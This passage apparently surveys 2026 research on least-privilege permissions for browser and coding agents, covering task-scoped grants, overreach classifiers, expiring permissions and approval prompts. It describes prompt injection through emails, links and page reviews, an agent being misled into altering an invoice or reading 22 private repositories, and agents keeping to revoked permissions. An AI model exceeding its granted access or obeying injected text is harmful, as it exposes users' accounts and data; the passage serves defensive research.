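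Judging actions during the task is harder for a model. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and an outside test in which it missed as many as 81%. Both tests involved coding tasks and they used different actions, so neither figure predicts how often a browser agent would overstep.

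The reply is strong against an attacker who controls only web pages, but it doesn't cover mistakes. A model that has read nothing malicious can still confuse a wishlist with a shopping cart. The reply also assumes that the user wrote the whole request. If the user pastes in text from an email, an attacker may have written part of it. Noyan acknowledges that a manipulated task description would lead the classifier to grant too much access.

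The reply also weakens when the task changes. Suppose the invoice email contains only a link to the supplier's billing site. Nobody could have included that site in the grant beforehand, so the agent has to stop or ask for more access. By then it has read the email, and an attacker may have supplied the link. The same problem arises in Google's Agent Origin Sets whenever the agent proposes a new origin.

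Setting limits within a page can also require a model to look at the page. *Prismata*, by Villa, Tan and colleagues, uses two models. One sees only the task and decides which kinds of content the agent needs, such as customer reviews. The other decides which buttons the agent may use. It judges each button by looking only at that button and the page elements that enclose it, so an instruction in a review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision.

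In a survey of more than 1,500 popular websites, only 1.2% of the sampled untrusted content was placed where this model would process it. After further checks, about 0.1% of cases remained unprotected. In tests, the defence cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. This approach needs no sitemap, so it could work on sites that never cooperate with *ceLLMate*.

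An agent can also learn to use less of the access it has. Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and rewarded it for finishing them without unnecessary access. The share of test runs in which it completed the task but used excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They reported the best of three training runs, and the other two did noticeably worse on a smaller test. They recommend using such training alongside permission checks, since it gives no guarantee if an attacker takes control of the agent.

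### Ending access when the task ends

Some tasks need different access at different steps. In the invoice example, the agent no longer needs the mail site once it has confirmed the amount. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses its title phrase for access that was justified for one step but remains available afterward. The paper's software for coding agents grants extra access for a step and removes it when the step ends.

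Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose shorter time limits for riskier permissions. In their example, an agent could hold permission to read something for up to 60 minutes but permission to change it for only 20, and it could give up either permission early. They have not yet tested the design with a real agent.

A time limit is only a rough way to detect the end of a task. If it is too short, the agent has to ask for access again partway through, and if it is too long, a misled agent keeps its access after the work is done.

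Removing access also doesn't remove what the agent remembers. If the user next asks it to post a question on a public forum, the agent could include details from the invoice even though it can no longer open the mail site. Parkinson and colleagues therefore record the kinds of information an agent has read, keep that record until the agent's whole context is discarded, and use it to decide which restrictions to apply.

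Agents have trouble when their permissions change. *CoSec* (2026) classified 795 security failures after such changes. In 29.9% of them, the agent carried on with earlier work or used earlier memory as if nothing had changed. In another 19.4%, it kept acting on a permission it had lost. A browser that enforces the grant can block forbidden requests in either case, but starting each task with a fresh context would also remove the earlier memory.

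### Tight grants and repeated prompts

A tighter grant leaves less for an attacker to use but is more likely to omit something the task needs. If every omission produces a prompt, people may start approving prompts without reading them. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, and Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of the risk. The figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been reasonable.

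Approving every action separately would make matters worse. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls to a service, and 26 needed at least five. Users would also have to check intermediate values they never specified. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these systems on wrongly denied requests and the burden on users as well as on blocked attacks, which would make Noyan's 21% as important as the 84.4%.

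Combining requests can reduce the burden of approving them. In a simulated attack by Parkinson and colleagues, a misled agent tries to read one private code repository after another. Each request uses part of a limited budget, and when the budget can't cover any more, the system groups the next 22 requests into one question. The owner then sees an agent asking for 22 private repositories when its task was to summarize some public messages, which is much easier to recognize as an attack than any single request.

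Another approach is to reserve prompts for the actions that matter most. In the invoice example, the agent reads a private inbox that strangers can send email to, then changes a financial record. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid that combination unless the owner approved an exception. SPIDES, the defence by Zverev and colleagues, requires approval whenever untrusted text may influence an action that uses the authority of the user's account, so it would also stop the agent before the change. PAuth would request approval because it can't verify the amount.

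The user would then see a question such as "Change bill 1042 from $480 to $840?" This is more useful than asking whether the agent may use `books.example`, because the user can check the amount against the invoice. The accounting site or the browser should supply the wording, because an attacker could mislead the agent into describing the change incorrectly.
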